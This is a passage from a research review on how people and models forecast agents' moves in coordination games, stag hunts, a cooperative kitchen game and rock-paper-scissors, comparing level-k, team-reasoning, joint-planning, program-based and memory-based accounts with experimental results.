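Joint planning often doesn't change the route either. If the runner is in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 board and the chasers are in the top right and bottom left corners, a chaser planning alone steps along the edge towards the runner. The joint plan also sends both chasers along the edges, which closes both exits. The forecasts would differ if one chaser had to guard a gap while the other closed in. But the level-1 team expects the runner to wander at random, so it has little reason to guard a gap. A level-2 team would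 have more reason, but Shum's method was too slow to compute level 2 for every position.

Participants in the tag study also knew who was on which side. In the three-hunter experiment, an observer had to work out the teams from the hunters' moves, and the level-k model could not represent them. In tag, both models had the teams and the shared reward built in. The tag study also asked for only a first move, which removed the other source of information, since a plan shows in how moves fit together over several turns. The study is therefore weak evidence against joint planning, although the interviews give reason to doubt that people expect it of strangers from the first move.

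### Meeting at the same stag

In coordination games, all players choose once and at the same time, so nobody has to watch anyone else. These games can also distinguish between theories that make the same predictions in the ordinary stag hunt.

Suppose A and B must each commit to one of three stags. Two of the stags are alike, and each pays both hunters 10 points if they both choose it. The third pays them 9 points each if they both choose it. A hunter who chooses a stag alone gets nothing, and there are no hares.

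Against a partner who picks a stag at random, going for a 10-point stag earns 10/3 ≈ 3.3 points on average, and going for the 9-point stag earns 3. A level-1 hunter therefore chooses one of the two 10-point stags at random. A level-2 hunter expects this and does the same. They earn 5 points each on average, as in the earlier example with two equally good stags.

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, explain why team reasoning gives a different answer. Nothing distinguishes the two better stags, so the players have no way to settle on one. The best plan both can follow is to go for the 9-point stag, which gives each player 9 points for certain.

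A single planner would send both hunters to the same 10-point stag. The joint-planning formula, which Shum and colleagues use, compares totals of 20, 20 and 18 points. At β = 1, it gives each 10-point stag a probability of 47% and the 9-point stag 6%. In this game, the usual joint-planning model gives nearly the same forecast as level-k, so a hunter who goes for the 9-point stag is evidence against both.

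The theories also make different predictions when the hunters prefer different stags. Suppose the first stag is worth 10 to A and 8 to B, the second is worth 8 to A and 10 to B, and the third is worth 9 to each.

| Forecast for A | First stag | Second stag | Third stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Single planner | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Team reasoning | 0 | 0 | 100% |

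Level-1 hunters each go for their own favourite stag. Level-2 hunters each expect this and go for the other's favourite, so two hunters at the same level always go for different stags. The single planner ranks all the stags equally because each is worth 18 points in total.

### What people choose

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reported two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. Faillo and colleagues describe a typical game as having four options that paid each player 10 and one that paid each player 9, with labels that didn't help players tell the options apart. In games of this type, large majorities in Amsterdam chose the team-optimal option, while people in Nottingham chose all the options about equally often.

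The Nottingham result contradicts both theories. Level-k predicts that a quarter of people choose each of the four 10s and nobody chooses the 9, while team reasoning predicts that everybody chooses the 9. About 20% of people chose each of the five options, so assuming that people choose at random would have been more accurate than either theory.

Bardsley and colleagues suspected that the difference came from other games in the same session, in which every option paid the same and only the labels differed. In Amsterdam, those labels made one option the odd one out. Players who had just learned to meet at the odd one out may have seen the lone 9 in the same way. If so, a few minutes of practice can determine whether people find a joint plan, and an observer would need to know what the players had done beforehand.

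The experiments with labels come closer to measuring predictions. Bardsley and colleagues asked one group to pick a label, another to guess what others had picked, and a third to try to choose the same label as a partner. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players match by relying on shared beliefs about which labels attract people before any reasoning, so people trying to match should choose the labels that the guessers name. In team reasoning, players can look for any rule that would lead both to the same label, even if few people would pick that label for its own sake.

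Suppose the labels are three smiling faces and a sad one. Most people asked just to pick one would presumably take a smiling face, and most people guessing their choice would expect that. Level-k players would then choose among the three smiling faces and match a third of the time, while team reasoners would all choose the sad face. Faillo and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller in which players often coordinated on labels with uniquely negative connotations, a result that level-k has trouble explaining.

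One of Bardsley and colleagues' experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Neither shows directly what people expect of players who are trying to coordinate, because the guessers were predicting the choices of people who had nobody to coordinate with. A fourth group, asked to guess the matching group's choices, would have supplied that evidence.

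### Which games bring out team reasoning

Faillo and colleagues tried to find out why the results vary. Their games had three options on which the players could meet. Two options were equivalent to each other and the third was always best for the team, but level-k predicted the third in some games and not in others. They tested three conjectures about what discourages team reasoning:

- The players prefer different outcomes.
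- The outcome that is best for the team pays them unequally.
- Each of the other outcomes, taken on its own, would be better for both players.

The results supported the last two. People were more likely to reason as a team when the team's best option shared the points more equally than the others, and less likely when both players would have done better by meeting at either of the other options. In the examples above, an observer should therefore expect more hunters to choose the third stag when the other two give 10 and 8 than when they give 10 each. Level-k and the single planner give no reason to expect the third stag to be the favourite in either game.

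Faillo and colleagues review evidence for the first conjecture from games with labels. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich found that people coordinated well on a salient label when both options paid the same, but did no better than chance once there was even a small conflict of interest. Isoni and colleagues found a milder effect in games that they presented as bargaining, where conflict reduced coordination but it stayed better than chance. This result counts against both team reasoning and the level-k model that Crawford and colleagues used.

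Faillo and colleagues conclude that no single theory is likely to explain coordination, mainly because different games evoke different reasoning, rather than because some people are team reasoners and others aren't. An observer's prior probability of a joint plan should therefore depend on the game. The three-hunter experiment used a uniform prior, which doesn't vary with the game, but this may have done little harm because all the scenes had the same payoffs.

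Faillo and colleagues also reject defending level-k by assuming that level-0 players reason as a team and higher-level players copy them, because this would make the theory trivial.

The games with identical options are a poor test of joint planning in the sense of one planner controlling everybody, because the planner and the team reasoner disagree there. A fairer test uses a game with one best plan that level-k players can't reach. Suppose two players each choose A, B or C. They get 10 points each if both choose A, 8 if both choose B, 7 if both choose C, 6 if one chooses B and the other C, and nothing if only one chooses A. Against a random partner, A earns 3.3 points on average, B 4.7 and C 4.3. Level-1 players therefore choose B, and so do players at every higher level. Both the planner and the team reasoner choose A.

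Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, used games in which the payoffs for failing to match steer level-k players away from the team's best outcome. Team reasoning was the most common behaviour. This is the best evidence from people's choices that they follow a joint plan when there is only one to follow. It is harder to explain by a lucky assumption about how level-0 players behave than success in a simple game like Hi-Lo is.

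Joint plans seem to become less common when the game is harder to understand. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence tested the two theories in 2014 with tables of three or four options per player. Faillo and colleagues interpret this work and a similar study from 2008 as showing some team reasoning, but with a large proportion of people behaving like level-0 or level-1 players. They suspect that the tables were too demanding for the participants. Their reading isn't neutral, since their coauthor Sugden is one of the founders of the theory of team reasoning, but it is plausible, because a team reasoner has to compare every combination of options, while a level-1 player only has to find the option with the best average payoff and can ignore the other player's points.

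### Who is chopping the tomato

In *Too Many Cooks*, Wang and colleagues asked observers about a purely cooperative kitchen game. Two or three cooks, who can't talk to one another, move around a grid to prepare a dish as quickly as possible. A recipe consists of subtasks such as taking a tomato to the knife or putting a chopped tomato on a plate. The cooks can divide the subtasks or work on one together, for instance by passing a tomato over a counter that neither can cross.

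The model, Bayesian Delegation, treats each way of assigning cooks to subtasks as a hypothesis. With two cooks and two subtasks there are four hypotheses, two in which the cooks work separately and two in which they share a subtask. The prior favours subtasks that the cooks can finish quickly and rules out any that they can't start yet. The model then updates the probabilities after each move using Bayes' rule, with softmax choice to allow for mistakes.

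The model's cooks also use these hypotheses to plan. A cook that thinks the other is on a different subtask best-responds to a simple model of what the other will do. If it thinks they are on the same subtask, it works out what a single planner would have both of them do and does its own part. Bayesian Delegation therefore combines level-k and joint planning, much as Composable Team Hierarchies does, but every cook receives the same reward, so there are no opponents.

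Wang and colleagues showed six short scenes to 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant made 51 judgments as the scenes unfolded, rating how likely it was that each cook was doing each subtask, alone or with the other cook. The researchers compared the average ratings with the full model and with four versions that lacked part of the inference. An earlier version of the experiment, with 45 participants, produced these correlations.

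| Model | What it leaves out | R |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | Nothing | 0.78 |
| Uniform priors | The initial preference for quick subtasks | 0.69 |
| Fixed beliefs | Learning from the cooks' moves | 0.69 |
| Divide and conquer | Two cooks sharing a subtask | 0.56 |
| Greedy | Any thought about the other cook | 0.17 |

With 60 participants, the full model again matched people better than all four alternatives. Leaving out shared subtasks worsened the match more than leaving out either the prior or the learning, which suggests that observers seriously consider that two cooks may be working together.

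The size of that damage depends partly on the questions asked. Participants rated shared subtasks as well as separate ones, and the divide-and-conquer model always gives zero when the question is whether both cooks are on the same subtask. The single-best-structure model in the three-hunter experiment had a similar handicap when people rated teams, but the handicap almost disappeared when people predicted moves.

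The gaps between the top three models are also less certain than they appear in the table. If the 51 judgments were independent, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.78 would run from 0.64 to 0.87, which includes 0.69 but not 0.56. Judgments from the same scene are related, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Knowing a cook's subtask, like knowing a hunter's goal, isn't the same as knowing their next move. Bayesian Delegation assigns a probability to each move under each hypothesis, so it could also forecast next moves, but Wang and colleagues compared only its subtask probabilities with people's answers.

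When predicting next moves, the model would probably make one kind of mistake that people wouldn't. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its cooks can't tell when they have finished their own part of a shared subtask. For example, one cook might have to pass lettuce and then a tomato across the counter for the other to chop. Once the lettuce is on the counter, a person would expect the first cook to fetch the tomato, but the model still treats that cook as busy with the lettuce until the other has chopped it.

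The simulated cooks also show where joint plans are necessary. Averaged over nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, pairs using Bayesian Delegation needed about 35 steps and completed 98% of the subtasks, while divide-and-conquer pairs needed about 72 steps and completed 61%. All five models did about equally well in the simplest case, a tomato dish in an open kitchen. Where a counter divided the kitchen completely, the divide-and-conquer and greedy cooks failed because they couldn't plan to pass food across it. These figures measure how well programs act, not how well they forecast, but an observer who can't represent a shared subtask would likewise have no good reason to expect a cook to carry a tomato to the middle counter and leave it there.

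### When expecting a joint plan improves a forecast

Including joint plans in a model made the most difference when one agent couldn't succeed alone. Catching a stag requires two hunters and cooking in a divided kitchen requires two cooks, and models without joint plans did badly in both settings. One chaser can catch a runner alone, and in that setting models with and without joint plans were hard to tell apart. The three studies also asked people different things, so the need for a partner may not be the only cause of this pattern.

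An observer also needs some reason to think that the agents have found the same plan. Such a reason is easiest to find when there is a single best plan, as in Bardsley and Ule's games, or when earlier moves have revealed the plan. Before anyone has moved, conflicting interests, identical options and complicated payoffs each make coordination less likely, and the tag players' distrust of their teammates suggests that people know this. On a grid, identical options may be a problem only briefly. If A steps towards the left-hand stag, B can see where to go, and an observer can predict that B will follow without knowing how the pair would have chosen between the stags in a single simultaneous move.

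A modified game of tag could test both conditions. The chasers would have to reach the runner on the same turn, as the hunters do with a stag, and only half the participants would see a few moves before forecasting the next one. If joint planning helps forecasts only when agents need each other and have begun to show their plan, it should beat level-k clearly among the participants who saw those moves and by much less among those who didn't.

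## Forecasting without a model of planning

Level-k, inverse planning and joint planning all forecast a move by working out what a reasoning agent would do, but an observer may not need to do this. Someone who has watched a hunter walk clockwise round the edge of the grid for ten turns can predict another clockwise step without knowing what the hunter wants. The forecast could come from a pattern in the hunter's past moves or from a script, meaning a familiar routine such as waiting for the green light and then crossing.

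Some of the earlier evidence fits this view. The outside observers in Hyndman and colleagues' replayed games forecast well only in the game where the players had settled into a fixed pattern. In Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's maze study, a habit would explain why people expected the agent to repeat a detour, but not why they expected it more strongly when the detour was longer. A tally of past detours ignores their length, whereas a model of planning uses it, because a longer detour takes more effort and is therefore better evidence that the agent meant to make it.

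### Programs as hypotheses

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* presents the most developed version of the script idea, a method called ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables). Each hypothesis is a short computer program that takes in the current scene and returns a move. ROTE makes a forecast as follows:

1. A language model reads the agent's moves so far, with the scene at each step, and writes up to 30 Python programs that could have produced them. The prompt asks for short programs and tells the model to assume that the agent switches between a few internal states and always acts the same way in the same circumstances.
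2. The prior probability of a program is the probability that the language model gave to its text. Longer programs tend to have lower priors, because each extra word multiplies in another probability below one.
3. Bayes' rule weights the programs by how well they reproduce the observed moves. ROTE replaces any program that got none of the last 20 moves right.
4. Each program proposes a next move, and ROTE adds up the weights behind each proposal. To forecast several steps ahead, it keeps running the same programs.

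Since a program names only one move, ROTE gives that move a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With n moves available, a program λ that was right r times and wrong w times therefore has

P(λ | moves) ∝ P(λ) × (1 − ε)ʳ × (ε / (n − 1))ʷ

In the earlier example, hunter A stays put while waiting for B. Suppose the language model writes two programs, "walk to the nearest hare", with a prior of 0.9, and "stay until B is next to the stag", with a prior of 0.1. With ε = 0.1 and five possible moves, the waiting program's probability rises to 80% after A stays once and to over 99% after A stays twice. The forecast probability that A stays a third time is then 89%. The observer who considered only the goals of stag and hare still gave staying a probability of about 3% after seeing A stay five times.

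ROTE does well here because the right hypothesis is on its list, and an inverse planner with "wait for B" on its list would do well too. ROTE differs in where the list comes from and what can go on it. Its hypotheses are programs, which need not be the best way of achieving anything, so ROTE doesn't require solving a planning problem for each one. However, the language model that writes the programs can also write one that searches for the shortest path to a block, which is a small planner, so ROTE can represent agents that plan as well as agents that don't.

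### ROTE against human predictors

The researchers tested ROTE in a 10 × 10 grid world with walls and coloured blocks, where a single agent can step in four directions, stay put, or pick up and drop a block. They wrote ten scripts for the agent, such as patrolling the walls clockwise or carrying green blocks to a corner. Ten people acted out each script as they understood it, without seeing the code. Another 25 people watched 20 moves by one of these players and predicted the next five. In another study, people did the same for agents that followed the scripts exactly.

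The table compares ROTE with three other methods. Behaviour cloning trains a neural network to imitate recorded moves. Direct prompting shows a language model the moves and asks for the next one. AutoToM automates inverse planning by having a language model propose goals and beliefs the agent might have, then using Bayesian inference to find the most likely action. The table shows the share of moves each method predicted correctly several steps ahead. Each figure is the method's best result over three language models and, for ROTE, over four versions of the method.

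| Method | Scripted agents | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Direct prompting | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| AutoToM | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Guessing among six actions | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The paper shows the scores of behaviour cloning and of the human predictors only in a chart. ROTE was significantly more accurate than behaviour cloning at predicting both scripted agents and human players. The researchers found no significant difference between ROTE and the human predictors on scripted agents, and report that ROTE reached human-level accuracy on human players' next steps. The human predictors had some advantages over ROTE, since they first saw three extra runs by the same agent and had to predict only five steps ahead instead of ten.

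ROTE matches human accuracy, but it may not predict the way people do. Two forecasters who are each right a third of the time may never be right about the same move. The researchers compared how often ROTE and people were right, but didn't check whether they gave the same answers. The breakdown by task suggests that they often didn't. ROTE was better at repetitive routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", while people were better at predicting a clockwise patrol or an agent moving all the blocks of one colour to a corner. ROTE is built to find short rules, so if people forecast mainly in the same way, it is odd that ROTE beat them on the simplest rules and lost to them when the agent had a goal.

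### Is inverse planning at fault?

We can't learn much about inverse planning from AutoToM's scores because they are too low. On human play, AutoToM did no better than guessing among the six actions, scoring 0.16 with one language model and exactly zero with the other two. A wrong theory of how people act would still be right some of the time by luck, so the most likely explanation for the zeros is that the system produced no usable answers with those two models. It also scored zero with the same two models in a household simulator with 19 possible actions, and its score of 0.05 with the third model was about what guessing would give.

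ROTE's accuracy also depends on the language model. In predicting human play, it was 0.30 to 0.33 with the best of the three models and 0.20 to 0.23 with the worst. All three were small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, and writing a ten-line program may be easier for such a model than listing an agent's possible beliefs and goals in a form a planner can use.

The choice of tasks also favoured ROTE. Eight of the ten scripts were patrols or fixed circuits, and the human players were acting out the same scripts. An agent that walks up and down for ever has no destination, so an inverse planner could explain it only with a goal such as "keep walking up and down", which restates the script. This is a limitation of inverse planning with a list of destinations, but it does not show how people forecast an agent that is trying to achieve something. In the household simulator, where agents pursue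 goals without seeing everything around them, ROTE did worse when the researchers forced its programs into a strict set of states and transitions. They suggest that traditional inverse planning may suit such settings better.

A fair comparison would use an inverse planner like Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's, with a list of goals written for this grid. It would include tasks with and without destinations, and score every method on how closely it matched the 25 observers' forecasts.

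### Scripts in games with several agents

All the human studies of ROTE involved one agent acting alone, and the researchers leave teams to future work. A program can take other agents' positions into account, so hunter B's script could be "go to the stag once C is beside it". That is enough to predict B's next step, because B reacts only to what has already happened. To predict B's step after that, the observer must also forecast C's move, which requires a set of programs for each hunter. Scripts for pairs could represent a joint plan that two people have carried out many times, such as one cook passing vegetables over a counter to another.

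ROTE received 20 moves before it made a forecast, while Shum and colleagues' participants in the three-hunter scenes saw at most three, by hunters they had never watched before. Hunter B's habits can't show up in so few moves, so any script that people used must have come from their general experience, such as an expectation that hunters keep moving in the same direction.

Changing the rewards would show whether observers forecast from scripts or by simulating plans. Suppose observers watch two hunters catch several stags together, then learn that a hare is now worth 15 points instead of 1. Half a stag is worth 10, so catching hares is now better for each hunter and for the pair. Observers who simulate planning, whether individual or joint, should expect the hunters to switch to hares on the next move, while observers who rely on the past pattern should expect another stag hunt.

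### Forecasting from memory

Instance-based learning offers another way to forecast without planning. The theory holds that people store each experience as a situation, an action and an outcome, and value an action by recalling how similar experiences turned out. The value of action a is a weighted average of the remembered outcomes xᵢ:

V(a) = Σ Pᵢxᵢ, where Pᵢ = exp(Aᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(Aⱼ / τ) and Aᵢ = ln Σ (t − t′)⁻ᵈ + noise

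Aᵢ is how easily memory i comes to mind at time t. It sums over the times t′ when that experience occurred, so recent and frequent experiences count for more. The usual settings are d = 0.5 for the speed of forgetting and τ ≈ 0.35. Suppose that stepping left from a square earned 10 points one turn ago and nothing four turns ago. Without the noise, the newer memory weighs about seven times as much as the older one, so stepping left is worth 8.8 points instead of the plain average of 5.

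Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) built an observer on this principle and compared it with 198 people. Both watched an agent move round an 11 × 11 grid containing four coloured objects, one of which was much more valuable to the agent than the others. They then predicted the agent's first step in a new grid and the object it would end up taking. In the hard grids, the valuable object was at least four steps further away than the nearest distraction.

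In simulations, the model predicted the first step correctly 55% of the time in easy grids and 34% in hard ones, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. People also predicted first steps less accurately in hard grids. The model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's on either question at any level of difficulty.

These are real next-action predictions, but they are weak evidence that people forecast from memory. Each person made only two predictions at each level of difficulty, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The model had 500 rounds of training, while people had 20. Nguyen and Gonzalez also did not compare the human answers with any other model, so an inverse planner might have matched them equally well. The model also relies on goals, since it infers which object the agent prefers before predicting the path.

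Participants' scores on tests of following nested beliefs, recognising false beliefs and taking another person's point of view did not correlate with how accurately they predicted the agent. This side result fits the planning theories less well, because if people forecast by working out what is in the agent's mind, those who are good at such reasoning should forecast better. But the tests had only four questions each, and an agent alone on a grid doesn't require reasoning about nested beliefs, so the lack of correlation isn't surprising.

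In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez put instance-based learning inside a level-k model. A medic and a firefighter each choose which of two rooms of a burning building to search, and the number of victims they rescue depends on both choices. The lower-level agent learns from the outcomes of its own choices and ignores its partner. The higher-level agent uses a copy of the lower-level agent to predict its partner's choice, then picks the room that goes best with that choice. The researchers call these levels 1 and 2, though in most level-k models an agent that ignores its partner is level 0.

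In simulations, pairs with one agent from each level did best, especially when the two needed to search different rooms. In an experiment that followed, 194 people played with computer partners whose choices they could not see, so that they would have to act like the lower-level agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned an average of 0.64 with the higher-level partner, 0.65 with the lower-level one, 0.54 with one that chose at random, and 0.86 with an ideal one.

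The higher-level partner seems to have failed because its forecasts were poor. With its standard settings, the model inside it matched at most 65% of people's choices between the two rooms. When the researchers adjusted five settings for each person, the match rose to 80%, and a simulation that replayed people's recorded choices showed some benefit from the higher-level partner when the person and partner needed to split up. The 80% figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers fitted the settings to the same choices they used to measure the match. The experiment collected only choice data, but it is another case in which the accuracy of a level-k forecast depended on its model of the bottom level.

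### Patterns in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is a good game for studying how people use patterns, because players can win consistently only by predicting their opponent's next move. The data record what people chose, but a high win rate shows that they forecast well. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) analysed the play of 218 people who each faced one of seven computer opponents for 300 rounds. Each opponent followed its own rule 90% of the time.

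| What the opponent's next move depended on | People's win rate |
|---|---|
| One previous move, its own or the player's (four opponents) | 58–67% |
| Its own previous move and whether it won, lost or tied (two opponents) | 40–41% |
| The previous result and the way it last changed its move (one opponent) | 34% |

Chance is 33%. People found the simple patterns quickly but barely exploited the more complex ones. An observer with a perfect memory would have done much better. In the middle row, the opponent's next move depends only on the two players' moves in the last round, which can combine in nine ways. Over 300 rounds each combination comes up about 33 times on average, which is plenty to learn a rule that holds 90% of the time. People evidently don't keep track of what the opponent does after each combination. They seem to look for a few kinds of pattern and miss the rest, much as the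 people who guessed words from lettered blocks considered only a few words at a time.

The researchers modelled this behaviour with an agent called Hypothetical Minds. A language model proposes, in ordinary words, rules that the opponent might be following, and the agent scores each rule by whether it predicts the opponent's next move. The score moves 30% of the way towards +1 after a correct prediction and towards −1 after a wrong one. A rule that is right 85% of the time therefore settles at around 0.7, the score at which the agent starts to rely on it. The agent resembles ROTE, but it uses sentences instead of programs and acts on the best rule instead of averaging over all of them.

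The table compares the agent with three reduced versions. The distance measures how far each one's win rates against the seven opponents were from people's, so lower is better. The correlation measures how closely the changes in its win rates over the 300 rounds followed the changes in people's.

| Version | Distance from people | Correlation with people's learning |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.53 | 0.38 |
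| Doesn't keep score of its rules | 0.74 | −0.23 |
| Reasons about the next move without proposing rules | 0.94 | −0.27 |
| Language model alone | 0.91 | −0.02 |
| One half of the people against the other half | 0.17 | 0.81 |

Proposing and testing rules about the opponent makes the agent play more like people, but it still matches them much less closely than two groups of people match each other. It also failed against an opponent that copied the player's previous move, which people exploited easily. When the researchers told the agent which rule its opponent was following, it won over 80% of its games against six of the seven opponents. They infer that the hard part is thinking of the right rule. This has not been tested in people, but giving some players the same hint would be an easy way to do it.

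All four versions use a language model, so the study doesn't show that testing rules fits people better than a simpler kind of pattern learning would. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) considers more kinds of model. It uses AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes programs and improves them step by step, to search for short programs that predict a player's next move. The data are 129,087 choices by 411 people against 15 computer opponents. Among the programs that best predict people's moves, the simplest favours moves that have worked before and also models what the opponent tends to do. So neither habit nor opponent modelling seems to be enough on its own, although a program that predicts well may not reflect the true causes of people's choices.

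The opponents that Cross and colleagues studied followed fixed rules, which gave people little reason to consider what the opponent expected of them. Some of the 15 opponents in the AlphaEvolve study, however, looked for patterns in the player's moves and played to beat the move they predicted. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people take such an opponent's expectations into account. Sixty-seven people played 150 rounds as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that took account of what the employee expected it to do. The researchers fitted a model that learns only which choices are rewarded, a model that also tracks the employer's past choices (fictitious play), and a model in which the employee anticipates how their own choice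 will influence the employer. The last explained people's choices best. Its advantage over a model with no learning was a little over two standard errors, so the support is moderate. People seem to rely on patterns when the opponent follows one, and to anticipate the opponent's response when it is reacting to them.

### When language models play and predict

The remaining evidence is about machines, not people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that Qwen 2.5 language models with up to 32 billion parameters keep the same level of reasoning throughout a repeated game. When four people repeatedly choose how much to contribute to a shared pot, their contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens a round, out of 20, as they learn what the others do. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size, and even the largest model almost always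 contributed in a known final round. By contrast, Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to its opponent in rock-paper-scissors and outperformed people. In the AlphaEvolve study, the strongest models also won more often than people did, and the program that best described Gemini 2.5 Pro had a more sophisticated model of the opponent than the program that best described people. A fixed level is therefore probably a limitation of smaller models.

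In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same language model collect eight targets without communicating. Each copy predicted which target the other would choose before making its own choice. When both had to pick the same target, the forecasts were right 74% to 92% of the time, depending on the prompting method and on whether the models had seen any earlier moves. When they had to pick different targets, the forecasts were right only 30% to 43% of the time, and seeing the other's past moves didn't help. The gap arises because each model is in effect predicting a copy of itself. If both expect the other to take the red ball, both will take it when they have to match, which makes both forecasts right, but both will take the blue one when they have to differ, which makes both forecasts wrong. Level-k players at the same level have the same problem, as when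 two hunters with different favourite stags each go for the other's favourite.
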